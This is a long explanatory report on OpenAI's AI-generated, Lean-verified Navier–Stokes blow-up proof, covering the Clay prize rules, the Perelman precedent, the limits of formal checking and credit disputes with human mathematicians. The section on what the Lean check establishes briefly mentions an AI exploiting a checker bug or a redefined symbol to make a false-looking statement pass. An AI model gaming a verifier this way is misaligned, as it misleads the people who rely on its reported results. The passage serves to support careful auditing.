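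The examination could take longer than the two-year minimum. The institute alone decides what counts as rigorous, so it could conclude that serious scrutiny began some months after publication. Scrutiny before publication does not shorten the wait. Mathematicians have been studying OpenAI's proof since September 2026, which may help it gain acceptance, but if a journal publishes it in 2027, the two years will start then.

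When the two years are over, the institute goes through these steps:

1. It determines whether mathematicians generally accept the solution.
2. If they do, it decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If it decides against, it can end the matter there with no prize.
3. If the solution does merit consideration, the institute appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, at least two of them experts in the area of the problem.
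4. The committee reports "within a reasonable time".
5. The institute decides on the award, after further investigation if necessary.
6. It pays the prize within 90 days of notifying the winner.

Only the last step has a fixed deadline; the others could take months or years. The institute does not have to explain a refusal.

If the institute cannot decide whether a solution is correct, who should be credited for it or whether an award is appropriate, section 8(c) lets it conclude that there will be no prize. It may reconsider if new information comes to light, but only after two more years.

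### Three possible timetables

The institute has announced no timetable for Navier–Stokes, so the dates below are inferred from the rules. The last column assumes that the institute notifies a winner on the first permitted day, which is unlikely because it cannot begin its detailed consideration before then.

| What happens | Earliest possible award | Payment deadline if the institute notifies a winner that day |
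|---|---|---|
| The institute accepts the release of 8 September 2026 under the exception | 8 September 2028 | 7 December 2028 |
| A qualifying journal publishes the proof on 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2029 | 30 August 2029 |
| No qualifying publication ever appears | No award | None |

The first timetable depends on counting the two years from the day OpenAI released the proof, even if the institute approves the outlet later. Section 4(b) supports this, since it counts from the publication of the solution. But one could argue that a website becomes a Qualifying Outlet only when the directors approve the relaxed conditions, in which case approval on 1 March 2027 would rule out an award before 1 March 2029. The rules do not address this point, and the institute has the power to interpret them.

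In the second timetable, the proof goes through a journal and the institute doesn't have to make an exception. The earliest award comes almost nine months later than in the first. Journal publication wouldn't rule out the first timetable, because the rules don't prevent the institute from later accepting the original release. The journal's referees might also provide evidence that helps persuade the institute's experts.

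In the third timetable, every specialist accepts the proof, but it stays on OpenAI's website, no journal publishes it, and the institute never uses its exception. Section 4(a) then rules out a prize, however long the proof has stood. The institute could award one only by changing its rules, which section 3(a) allows.

### Perelman's proof and the only award so far

The institute has awarded the prize once, for a solution that its author never submitted to a journal. Grigori Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, posted three preprints on arXiv in November 2002, March 2003 and July 2003. Together they prove the Poincaré conjecture and the geometrization conjecture, a much broader statement about three-dimensional spaces.

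Perelman built on the work of Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician who had introduced Ricci flow in 1982. Ricci flow gradually changes the shape of a space so that its curvature evens out, much as heat spreads through metal. Hamilton hoped to use it to turn a complicated space into a recognizable one, but parts of the space can pinch and form singularities before the process is finished. Perelman found a way to control these singularities, cut them out and let the flow continue.

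The preprints were terse, and other mathematicians spent years filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes on them in 2003 and published a full version in Geometry & Topology in 2008. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a long account in the Asian Journal of Mathematics in June 2006. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book on the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which the American Mathematical Society and the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2007.

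The rules of the time also called for a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or "such other form as the SAB [scientific advisory board] shall determine qualifies". The board could therefore treat Perelman's proof as published either by accepting his arXiv preprints as another form of publication or by counting the accounts that other mathematicians had published.

The institute announced the award to Perelman on 18 March 2010, after a special advisory committee had considered the case. The committee's members were the mathematicians Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles.

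The date of the award does not show which publication the institute counted. The two-year wait would have ended in July 2005 if counted from the last preprint, in June 2008 from Cao and Zhu's article, and in 2009 from Morgan and Tian's book, all before the award. *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (Naru News, 2026) points out that more than seven years passed between Perelman's first preprint and the prize. If OpenAI's proof took equally long, an award would come in early 2034.

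Perelman declined the Millennium Prize money on 1 July 2010, having already refused the Fields Medal in 2006. According to Daily Baltic, he turned the prize down because the institute had not also given it to Hamilton. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that the decision was unfair because Hamilton had contributed no less to the solution than he had. The institute later used the money to fund the Poincaré Chair, a temporary position for young mathematicians at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris.

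Perelman's case is a helpful precedent for OpenAI on publication, because the institute was willing to reward a solution whose author had bypassed the journals, once others had worked through it. Lei and Ren's exposition, which appeared within three months, could serve a similar purpose for Navier–Stokes. The precedent is weaker on authorship. Perelman put his name to the preprints and lectured on them in the United States in 2003, so the institute had a known person who could explain the proof and receive the award.

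### What the 2018 revision changed

The directors of the Clay Mathematics Institute adopted the present rules on 26 September 2018. These rules replace all earlier statements of the rules. A version from the institute marked 28 June 2018 appears to have the same wording.

The revision kept the two-year wait and the basic requirement of a refereed publication, but it spelled out the exception. Before 2018, a parenthesis in the rules let the scientific advisory board accept another form of publication, without setting a test. Under the 2018 rules, experts must first advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and the directors must approve the board's recommendation. Perelman's preprints would still have needed the exception under the new rules, because arXiv does not referee papers. By 2006, several detailed accounts of his proof were available, so the institute could probably have found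 experts to give that advice.

Another change matters more for a proof found by AI. The rules that the 2018 document replaced barred the advisory board from recommending a prize for anyone who had not made a "major personal contribution" to the understanding of the field in the published solution. They also barred it from investigating in detail any solution that was not a major advance. Both restrictions applied however the official problem descriptions were worded.

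Under those rules, the institute would have had to identify a person whose own contribution was large enough, which could have been difficult because AI agents found the central argument. Critics who see the external force as a loophole could also have argued that the proof met the wording without being a major advance. The 2018 rules contain neither requirement, although section 4(d) still gives the institute some discretion.

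## General acceptance and what a computer-checked proof contributes

The Lean check settles whether OpenAI's theorem is true. The 2018 rules also require general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute has not announced whether the proof has gained it. By early December 2026, two mathematicians had rebuilt the whole argument in their own terms and others had studied parts of it. That is a good start for three months, but the rules call for at least two years of examination.

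### How the institute judges acceptance

Section 4(c) makes acceptance "in the global mathematics community" a condition of any award. Section 7(a)(i) lists the evidence that the Clay Mathematics Institute may consider:

- the number and quality of articles, books and other publications in which independent researchers discuss the solution;
- the number and quality of international conferences and other professional meetings that discuss it;
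- the number and quality of awards that recognize it;
- any other factors that the institute considers signs of consensus.

The rules set no minimum for any of these, and the institute does not have to use them all. Because the publications must come from independent researchers, OpenAI's own papers and posts do not count toward the first item. The list measures how mathematicians respond to a proof, not what the proof contains. The rules do not mention computer verification, but the last item is broad enough for the institute to consider it.

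Perelman's proof did well by these standards, thanks to the long accounts that other mathematicians published and the offer of a Fields Medal.

### Correctness, acceptance and understanding

A proof is correct if every step follows from earlier ones, whether or not anyone accepts it. Mathematicians accept a proof when they are willing to rely on its result in their own work. They understand it when they can explain why the theorem is true and which ideas the proof depends on. For most of history, correctness, acceptance and understanding went together, because the only way to check a proof was for somebody to follow it.

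Computers have gradually separated them. Gamburd (2026) goes through the main cases in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, a long essay on OpenAI's proof. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. The Flyspeck project went a step further in 2014, when it formally verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In both cases people had devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. Gamburd thinks OpenAI's proof is different because the agents assembled the strategy, on a scale that no author could have supervised.

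Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on the forced Euler equations shows that a proof can be correct and understood even when its text is poor. They had verified their proof in Lean, but Buckmaster acknowledged in Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that the English explanation their language models wrote was barely readable. He was still able to explain the main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

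The mathematician Andreas Thom, whom Gamburd quotes, compares a formal proof to the detection of a new star. Astronomers then know something is there but still have to work out what it is and why it matters.

### What the Lean check establishes

A successful check shows that the theorem in the file follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it. A fairly small program called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to trust the much larger software that helps people and AI systems write proofs.

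Lean's kernel checks every line that the theorem depends on, even though OpenAI's code is far too long for a referee to read. Gamburd puts the code at 616,000 lines, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives about 230,000. The repository also contains the Euler proof, which may account for some of the difference.

A reader still has to trust a few things:

| What the reader trusts | What could go wrong | How to test it |
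|---|---|---|
| The checking program | A bug lets an invalid step through | Replay the proof, ideally in a checker that other people wrote |
| The axioms | The author adds an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove | Have Lean list the axioms used, and look for any beyond the three standard ones |
| The statement and its definitions | A familiar word or symbol has an unusual meaning in the file | Read the definitions, or run Comparator with a statement that somebody else wrote |

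Mathematicians routinely use the three standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice. In *Checking large AI generated projects* (2025), a post on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute noted that people often stop after compiling the code, looking at the axioms and running a second checking tool. He thought they should also ask how anyone knows that the statement is correct, and whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean.

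Definitions are the easiest of these to overlook. An earlier post, *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), gives a two-line example that proves 1 + 0 = 0. Its first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication. Since 1 times 0 is 0, the theorem is true under the new meaning, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The usual tools report no problem, and Lean still displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". A person will notice the change only by looking up what the plus sign means in that file.

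A trick of this kind is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's result, since Lei and Ren have proved the same breakdown in prose.

### Who has re-run the code

Checking the code takes little effort. The instructions in *NavierStokesAndEuler* specify which version of Lean to install and give two commands. The first downloads Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, and the second builds the proofs.

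Santibañez-Leal appears to have done the only named and dated outside re-run, reported on 17 September 2026 on Zenodo, a public research archive. According to Gamburd, Santibañez-Leal rebuilt the code, replayed the proof and audited its axioms. The work did not include "the check of the corollary", which seems to mean the comparison with statements C and D.

Gamburd had looked for a more complete audit, in which someone outside OpenAI compiled the code on a clean machine, examined its imports and axioms, and confirmed that its theorems were the official ones. As of 20 September he had found no announcement of one. He said the first question a referee would ask is whether anyone had done this.

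Other people have probably compiled the code without announcing it. The files are public, so a failed build would be easy to demonstrate, and nobody appears to have reported one. A complete audit by a named group would still be useful to the institute, because its experts could cite the audit instead of relying on this indirect evidence.

### Where the paper and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI's paper and its Lean code prove the same theorem, but not always in the same way. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argue that it does not show the written proof is correct, because an AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may end up with a different argument from the written one.

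They first demonstrate this on a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, so the check succeeded even though the written proof was wrong.

In OpenAI's paper, they found a mismatch at Lemma 8.6, which supports the construction of the oscillating pulses. The lemma concerns a periodic function F of two variables whose average is zero. N is the rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The paper and the Lean code bound its size as follows:

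Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value of F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

The paper's stronger estimate can be confirmed by hand. When F is split into waves of frequency k, control of m + 4 derivatives makes the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Undoing N raises the exponent by 1, and taking m derivatives of the result raises it by m. That leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean code sums a series with exponent 4 instead, so it needs the extra derivative.

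The other mismatch is in the proof that any bounded-energy solution must coincide with OpenAI's flow until the breakdown. Both the paper and the Lean proof must bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on a measure of how much the two velocities differ, and its proof cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem and compensates with an inequality involving the gradient of the velocity difference, so its final bound also depends on that gradient.

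Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and neither mismatch is an error in the paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it does not establish how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its Lean version. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI used to write the Lean proof, took just over three minutes to identify each mismatch once the researchers had pointed it to the passage.

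The documented differences are in intermediate estimates, not in the final theorem, so *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* is misleading when it describes this as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The differences matter for publication and understanding. Journal referees will read the paper, and they cannot assume that Lean has checked its lemmas.

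### The examination since September

Experts had little basis for judging the proof at first. Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France said the announcement was symbolically "a big moment" but that he had not read the paper, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Later in September, Gamburd wrote that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages. He also cited The Economist's observation that the paper had little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

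The first detailed study by specialists, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), came the same month. OpenAI's flow has a core that is perfectly symmetric about an axis, and its speed and gradients grow at particular rates. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved that a flow with both features cannot break down if the force is analytic in space and its first two derivatives stay bounded. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere.

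The first step is to prove that an analytic force would make the flow analytic too, at every moment before the breakdown. Since the core is symmetric, the whole flow would then have to be symmetric. The last step is to prove that a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays bounded.

This does not contradict OpenAI's theorem. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region but not inside it. However, a force of zero is analytic, so the result does prevent anyone from obtaining an unforced breakdown by switching off the force near the singularity and keeping the two features.

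Constantin and colleagues state that they have not verified the construction, though they read it closely enough to list the statements they rely on, with page locations. Their paper is evidence that independent researchers are discussing the proof, which the institute may count toward general acceptance, but not that they have confirmed it.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have done the most thorough work. They divided OpenAI's argument into two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) constructs the vortex, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) adds the pulses that keep the force smooth.

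Lei and Ren's simplified proof of 27 November runs to more than 110 pages and changes both halves. The original construction builds the vortex through successive corrections, with an infinite sum at the end. Lei and Ren assemble an exact vortex from a finite number of pieces and remove three stages of the original design. For the pulses, OpenAI corrects the velocity and pressure in repeated cycles, each dealing with the error left by the one before. Lei and Ren instead set up an equation whose solution gives the corrections for a whole range of scales at once, and prove that the solution exists.

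They also identify two ideas they took from OpenAI. One is a way to adjust the vortex in one place without disturbing it elsewhere. The other is to cancel the infinite part of the force with a combination of two families of pulses. Picking out the ideas that matter and replacing the parts that don't is good evidence of understanding. Gamburd's remark about unread pages is probably out of date too, since it is hard to see how anyone could simplify the whole argument without working through it.

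Other mathematicians have begun to build on the result, for example in the November work on the density of forces that produce blow-up. No one appears to have published evidence of an error in OpenAI's paper that affects the theorem.

There is less of the other kinds of evidence in section 7(a)(i). Buckmaster lectured at New York University on 23 September, but the lecture was titled "Mathematics in the Age of AI". There appears to have been no major conference devoted to the proof and no award for it. On the day of the announcement, the American Mathematical Society called the proof "a milestone advance in human knowledge", and the European Mathematical Society used similar language two days later. On 15 September, the French mathematical society raised concerns about ethics and energy use, but not about the mathematics. These statements show that mathematicians took the result seriously,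 but the earliest came too soon to reflect a careful reading.

Wider understanding has come more slowly. The magazine Plus Maths introduced its 2 November podcast with Chris Budd, a mathematician at the University of Bath, by writing that there was "still a lot of confusion about what has actually been proved and how".

### Whether the check makes the two-year examination unnecessary

One could argue that a computer-checked proof should not have to wait two years. The argument runs as follows:

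1. The examination exists to find out whether a solution is correct.
2. Lean finds errors more reliably than human readers do.
3. The theorem in OpenAI's Lean files is the one the institute asked for.
4. The code compiles and adds no axioms of its own.
5. The examination therefore has nothing left to find.

The claim about reliability is strong, because human readers skip steps and get tired, whereas the kernel checks each step the same way. The institute also wrote its rules when formal proofs were much rarer. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says producing one was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and points out that OpenAI released its formal proof together with the readable one.

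The claims about the theorem and the code are also well supported. Addressing the remaining doubts requires a careful audit, which would take days or weeks rather than two years.

The argument is weakest in its claim about the purpose of the examination. The rules distinguish correctness from acceptance. Section 6(f) uses the phrase "likely to be correct" and section 8(c) refers to "the correctness of a solution", but section 4(c) requires "general acceptance". If the institute had wanted only a test of correctness in section 4(c), it could have used that word again. Its list of evidence also supports this reading, because conferences and awards are a poor way to find errors but a reasonable way to learn what mathematicians think of a result.

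In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the principles of the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On this view, a Lean check can establish that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still need time to understand why it is true.

That reply is not conclusive, because the rules do not mention "understanding". Mathematicians can also accept a proof without fully understanding it, as they did with the four-color theorem, which they rely on even though nobody has checked all its cases by hand. A supporter of the original argument could say that if every specialist trusts Lean, the proof already has general acceptance and the institute is adding a requirement. The institute can do this, since section 4(c) leaves the judgment to its sole discretion.

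The two-year minimum has no exception for proofs that everyone already believes, so the institute would have to change its rules to shorten the wait, even if it agreed with the supporter.

The computer check changes how mathematicians can use the two years. Those who studied Perelman's preprints had to establish whether the proof worked, whereas readers of OpenAI's proof know from the start that the theorem is true. If they find a gap in the paper, they can look in the Lean code for an argument that fills it, and they can spend more of their time simplifying and explaining the proof.

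### De Domenico's objection

Two days after the announcement, Manlio De Domenico (2026), who writes about complex systems, complained in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that basic standards of scientific communication disappear "as soon as AI enters the story". He called OpenAI's work a "proposed solution" and criticized the company for writing that it "resolves" the problem. He thought it would have been enough to say that the result could be historic if the argument survived scrutiny.

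The title of his post is correct. Only the institute can officially recognize a solution, and it has not done so. OpenAI did not claim otherwise in its announcement. It wrote that its proof resolves the problem by establishing statements C and D. This mathematical claim is true because the proof is valid, whether or not the institute makes an award.

Topologists treated the Poincaré conjecture as a theorem for most of the years between Perelman's last preprint and the institute's award, although it had not yet been "officially" solved in De Domenico's sense.

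His complaint about communication has more merit. OpenAI first announced the result on a press call, and The Next Web initially reported that nobody had seen the proof. Reporters could not yet judge the claim. But by the time De Domenico wrote, the paper and the Lean code had been public for two days, and anyone who doubted the theorem could run the check.

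## Credit for earlier and concurrent human work

The 2018 rules let the institute share an award with people whose published ideas a solution depends on. The obvious candidates are Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, who had spent several years constructing cases in which fluid equations break down under an external force. OpenAI's proof follows a related strategy with a different central mechanism. Buckmaster and Alpöge have a weaker claim under this rule because they released their results after OpenAI's agents had finished. Their dispute with OpenAI could still affect the award, since the institute may refuse to make one if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

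### What sections 8(b) and 8(c) provide

Under section 8(b), the Clay Mathematics Institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution under consideration". If it does, the institute may, but need not, mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend including its author in the award, or both.

Section 8(b) does not mention Qualifying Outlets, so a preprint probably counts as published. The word "insights" is broader than "theorems" and could cover a strategy that its inventor never managed to apply to the prize problem. The hard requirement is "crucially", because every proof in this field uses earlier mathematics.

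The claim that a proof depends on earlier work could mean that the proof would fail without the earlier idea, which experts can judge by comparing the papers. It could also mean that the solver got the idea from the earlier author. Checking this for OpenAI's proof would require knowing what the agents read and what their model had learned in training.

Under section 8(c), the institute can refuse a prize solely because attribution is uncertain, even if the proof is correct. If it refused and decisive evidence emerged on 1 March 2029, it could not reconsider before 1 March 2031.

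### The forced blow-up papers

*Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, 2024) describes its main result and the Euler papers that led to it. The table also includes the work on the equations for porous media, which describe fluid seeping through a material such as sand. Publication details come from *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026).

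| Work | Equations that break down | External force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng (Annals of PDE, 2025) | Euler, three dimensions | None, but the flow is not fully smooth at one point |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (preprint, 2023) | Euler, three dimensions | Has a first derivative in space, but need not have a second |
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng (preprint, 2024; Archive for Rational Mechanics and Analysis, 2026) | Navier–Stokes with much weaker viscosity | Has a first derivative in space, but need not have a second |
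| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (preprint, 2024) | Porous media, two dimensions | Smooth in space, but not uniformly smooth in space and time |

None of these papers proves statement C, which requires full viscosity and a force with derivatives of every order.

Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, explains the method behind this work. The flow is a sum of infinitely many layers of spinning fluid, each smaller than the one before and closer to a single point. It develops as follows:

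1. A small force creates a layer.
2. The larger layer around it deforms it and makes it grow.
3. The force creates a still smaller layer inside it.
4. The layer that has just grown makes the new one grow, and so on.

Each round takes less time than the last, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. To keep the calculation manageable, the method ignores small effects, such as the influence of an inner layer on the outer ones. The force then makes up for the resulting errors, but these may be rough, which would make the force rough too.

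Viscosity makes this much harder. In the 2024 paper, viscosity damps a wave of frequency k at a rate proportional to kᵅ, so a larger α damps fine detail more strongly. Real viscosity has α = 2, while the theorem covers values of α below (22 − 8√7)/9, or about 0.093. Real viscosity damps a wave of frequency 1,000 a million times as fast as a wave of frequency 1, but with α = 0.09 the difference is less than a factor of two.

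A rough calculation in the paper shows where the limit comes from. Suppose layer n spins with strength Aₙ and oscillates at frequency Mₙ. The layer outside it stretches it at a rate of about Aₙ₋₁, while viscosity damps it at a rate of about Mₙᵅ, so growth requires

Mₙᵅ ≤ Aₙ₋₁

Strong layers also disturb themselves, and the force has to absorb that error as well. Let s measure the smoothness of the force's first derivative, so that over a short distance d the derivative changes by at most about dˢ. Together, the requirements give

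s ≤ (1 + α)/2 − √(3α)

Without viscosity, the right side is 1/2, which matches the 2023 result for Euler. It falls to zero when α reaches 5 − 2√6, or about 0.101, and other errors lower the limit to 0.093. The limit of the method in this form was therefore far below α = 2.

### What OpenAI's proof shares with these papers

OpenAI's construction and the layer method share four steps. Both start from a flow that blows up and define the force as whatever the flow needs to satisfy the equations. Both use a very small force to start disturbances that the larger flow amplifies. In both, the disturbances become finer as the blowup approaches. Both also add corrections that remove the roughest remaining parts of the force.

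The disturbances have different effects, however. Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, the fine waves barely affect the larger flow. The breakdown is a succession of sets of waves, each growing until it dominates and then amplifying the next, finer set.

In OpenAI's flow, the breakdown happens in a single vortex whose core keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks. The pulses around the core affect the larger flow. This effect is negligible in the layer method, but here the force would become infinite without the pulses. OpenAI thus adds a core that works at full viscosity and a way for fine waves to act back on it.

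OpenAI's paper credits other mathematicians for its closest precedents. It cites Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi for using oscillations to produce a required transfer of momentum in the Euler equations, and Alexander Lifschitz, Eliezer Hameiri, Susan Friedlander and Misha Vishik for work on the growth of waves on a background flow. If section 8(b) covers individual techniques, these mathematicians may have as good a claim as Córdoba and his colleagues.

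The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) supports giving more credit to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Its four signatories, all current or incoming presidents or vice-presidents of the society, wrote that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and follows a closely related strategy, and they pointed to references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper. In the copy dated 8 September, however, those references are a paper by Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, a work by Euler and Fefferman's problem description. None of the sixteen references is to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa or Zheng. The society may have used a different version, or OpenAI's separate paper on the Euler equations.

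Specialists who have written about the method since then differ in how they relate it to earlier work. Notes by Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, list OpenAI among those who have used layer cascades. But the notes contrast cascades with self-similar solutions, which repeat one shape at smaller scales, and the core of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes flow is self-similar, so the listing may refer to OpenAI's work on the Euler equations. Lei and Ren, who rebuilt the Navier–Stokes proof, attribute the two ideas they reuse to OpenAI and mention forced singularities in related equations only in their survey of other results.

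The earlier papers were public, and the agents could have read them in their stored copy of the internet. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether they did. The agents' messages to each other would probably show this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them.

On the public evidence, Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng showed that using an external force was a promising approach to fluid equations, and OpenAI found a different way to use one at full viscosity. That would justify mentioning the three mathematicians in a prize citation, but it is a weaker reason to give them part of the money, because OpenAI's proof does not seem to need their mechanism.

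### Whether they could receive the prize

On 12 September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted section 8(b) and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, on the grounds that their program had led to the success and the institute cannot pay an AI. The post left out Zheng, who co-wrote the paper closest to Navier–Stokes.

The rules make this outcome possible but awkward. Section 8(b) provides for "the inclusion of the author of prior work in the award", which suggests that the author would share the award with a solver. The possible outcomes in section 8(a) include an award to one person and an award divided among "multiple solvers", but none of the three has solved the problem. The institute would have to interpret "inclusion" as allowing an award without a solver, which it has the power to do. It would also have to decide that the debt to their work was crucial.

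The only precedent is discouraging, since the institute did not include Hamilton in its award for the Poincaré conjecture even though Perelman's proof used Hamilton's Ricci flow throughout.

### The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge began working on the layer method about a year before OpenAI's announcement, hoping to make it work with a completely smooth force. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and involved no agreement with their employers. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex throughout. The dates below come from his account and OpenAI's.

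| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Until early August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make slow progress and obtain a breakdown for porous media |
| 15 August | They obtain breakdowns with a smooth force for the Euler and Boussinesq equations |
| 22 August | They verify an AI-written proof in Lean and start turning it into something readable |
| 1 September | OpenAI's researchers hear a rumor that somebody has resolved two Millennium problems, and start their own effort |
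| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge will soon post work; the mathematician asks for details "to avoid competing" and offers computing power |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the result |
| Night of 7–8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results |
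| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof about twelve hours later |

Their main result is breakdown for the Euler equations under a force that is smooth in both space and time. They proved the same for porous media and for the Boussinesq equations, in which differences in density drive the flow. According to Tao, earlier work on similar equations had achieved only limited smoothness. Buckmaster believed they had also proved breakdown for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but they held that paper back because the Lean check had not finished.

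Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu name Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the title of their paper, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-up to Uniformly Space-time Smooth Forcing*. They adapt the 2024 argument on porous media so that the force is smooth up to and including the moment of breakdown. In their example, the density approaches a limit as that moment nears, but its rate of change in space becomes infinite. Buckmaster wrote that the ideas behind this approach belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

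### Whether their results count as "prior"

Buckmaster and Alpöge published first, so their results are "prior" if section 8(b) compares publication dates. But that is not enough to meet the test, because OpenAI's agents had completed their proof by 5 September and could not have depended on anything first published two days later.

The test could be met only if their ideas had reached OpenAI's model before publication, for example through training data. But those ideas were unpublished at the time, and section 8(b) covers published insights. The institute would have to interpret "published" broadly or treat the matter as one of attribution under section 8(c).

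The mathematics does not show an obvious dependence either. A breakdown without viscosity does not imply one with viscosity, and OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes search from its own Euler result, which is stronger than theirs in that it uses no force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof on 22 August. If they had posted it that day, their work would clearly have been prior to OpenAI's. They waited because they wanted readers to see a proper mathematical argument first. Section 8(b) gives no credit for waiting for that reason, which is a gap in the rule.

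### The dispute with OpenAI

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster's main question to OpenAI was whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, and they did not answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI replied publicly on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identified data lacks details that would identify the user, but it could still contain mathematics.

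The dates leave this possibility open. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof on 15 August. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August and switched to a further-trained version during the search. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* adds that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual customer or under an enterprise agreement, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on his drafts.

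OpenAI's best argument is that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler theorems are different. This makes it unlikely that the model reproduced their proof, but it is weaker evidence against a subtler influence, such as the model having become better at a certain kind of construction. Only OpenAI has the training records that could settle this, and it does not appear to have published an audit of them.

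Authorship is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI made him two proposals on 6 September. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the other, he would post Euler, then write the Navier–Stokes paper alone and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had resolved the problem. He declined both. Live Science reports his allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice pushed to exclude Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster says Bubeck cited Alpöge's job at Anthropic as the obstacle. The article's title is the reply Buckmaster says he received when he told OpenAI he would go public.

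OpenAI describes the same contact as an offer of a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognizing the pair's priority. It says it made the offer because the rumor led it to believe that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It also offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof. In its announcement, OpenAI congratulates both mathematicians and recognizes their priority on forced Euler, but does not address the allegation about Alpöge's authorship.

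The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had only given the model the problem statement, and that he learned during the calls about the team, the easier problems tried first and the enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's published account includes all three. Buckmaster also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

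He found the choice of a forced breakdown suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on it. But OpenAI had given some of its agents statements C and D, which allow a force, so those agents did not need private information to try that route.

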